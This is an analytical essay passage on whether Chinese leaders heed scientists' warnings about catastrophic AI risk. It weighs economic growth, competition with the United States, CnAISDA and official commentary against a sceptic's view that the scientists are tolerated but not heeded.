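Growth is the most obvious reason. DeepSeek's chief executive met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi in the weeks after the company released its R1 model in January 2025. No signatory is known to have had a comparable meeting with Xi about catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues write that the leadership's priority at the time was to spread AI quickly through the economy and reduce dependence on foreign technology.

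China's leaders also want to catch up with the United States, so a slowdown looks unattractive to them. If both countries stopped at today's level, the American lead might become permanent, and if only China stopped, the lead would grow. American officials have done little to reassure them. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that US laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

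The saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security sums up this reasoning in a form any official can use. It has some merit, because a country that depends on a rival's AI is vulnerable to that rival, and poor countries have often suffered more from lacking a technology than from having it. But it assumes that people will survive their mistakes and can correct them later, which the scientists warning of extinction dispute.

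Ding tried to reconcile the two aims in Davos by comparing AI to driving on a highway, where nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. This is a good argument for funding safety research, and it is close to Zhou Bowen's view that safety should keep pace with capability. But Ding's brakes are meant to let the driver go faster. Zeng thinks nobody knows how to build the brakes for superintelligence, in which case it is sensible to slow down.

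Chinese coverage of the American talks also shows which risks are easiest to discuss at home. A commentary on the state-run China Economic Net, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), presented the new dialogue as a way to cooperate and to manage risks, which it listed as false information, leaks of private data, algorithmic discrimination and malicious use. It called for controllable systems but did not mention extinction, and it warned that technological and trade barriers would hold back both countries' industries. The foreign ministry made a similar complaint in November about a supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, saying that AI was the common wealth of humanity and no place for closed circles (China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026)).

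### Are the scientists tolerated but not heeded?

A sceptic can explain all of this conduct without supposing that any leader listened to the scientists. Beijing wanted to take part in international meetings on AI safety, so it let some respected professors create a body to represent China there, with no budget and no power over Chinese companies. Companies signed promises that were easy to keep. Diplomats agreed to talk about AI with the United States, in the middle of trade negotiations, when a frightening American model gave both governments a reason to. The government did not take the scientists' advice when it would have meant a real sacrifice, such as requiring proof of safety before release or stopping short of superintelligence.

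On this view, the professors are useful because their warnings make China look responsible without requiring anyone to act. The sceptic can also point out that Chinese regulators can impose strict tests when they care about a danger, as they do with political content. If leaders feared catastrophe as much as dissent, they could presumably require tests for biological weapons too.

The best reply is that a government can take a warning seriously without doing everything the scientists ask. CnAISDA would probably not exist in its present form without Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng, and it gave them an official platform for ideas that had belonged to a few individuals. China also took about four years to get from its first alarm about recommendation algorithms to binding rules, and CnAISDA is less than two years old. Unilateral restraint would make little sense to Chinese leaders while Trump was resisting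 new limits, so their failure to slow down doesn't show that they dismiss the risk.

People inside the state's security institutions also appear to read the scientists' statements. After TC260 published its first framework, researchers at the national Zhongguancun Laboratory wrote a commentary on it for a journal overseen by a government centre that evaluates information security. They described catastrophic AI risks as "unknown unknowns" and quoted Geoffrey Hinton and the IDAIS meeting in Venice. These quotations are a much more direct connection than a similar phrase in a speech by Xi, though the researchers were explaining a policy that TC260 had already written.

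The reply works well for measures that are easy to adopt, such as a network of institutes, shared testing methods and an emergency contact, but badly for demands that would limit what companies can build or release. Chinese leaders may be slowly moving towards accepting those limits, as they did with algorithms, or they may never intend to accept them. If a regulator delayed a major Chinese model because of catastrophic risk, that would be strong evidence that leaders are moving towards acceptance, but none seems to have done so by early December 2026.
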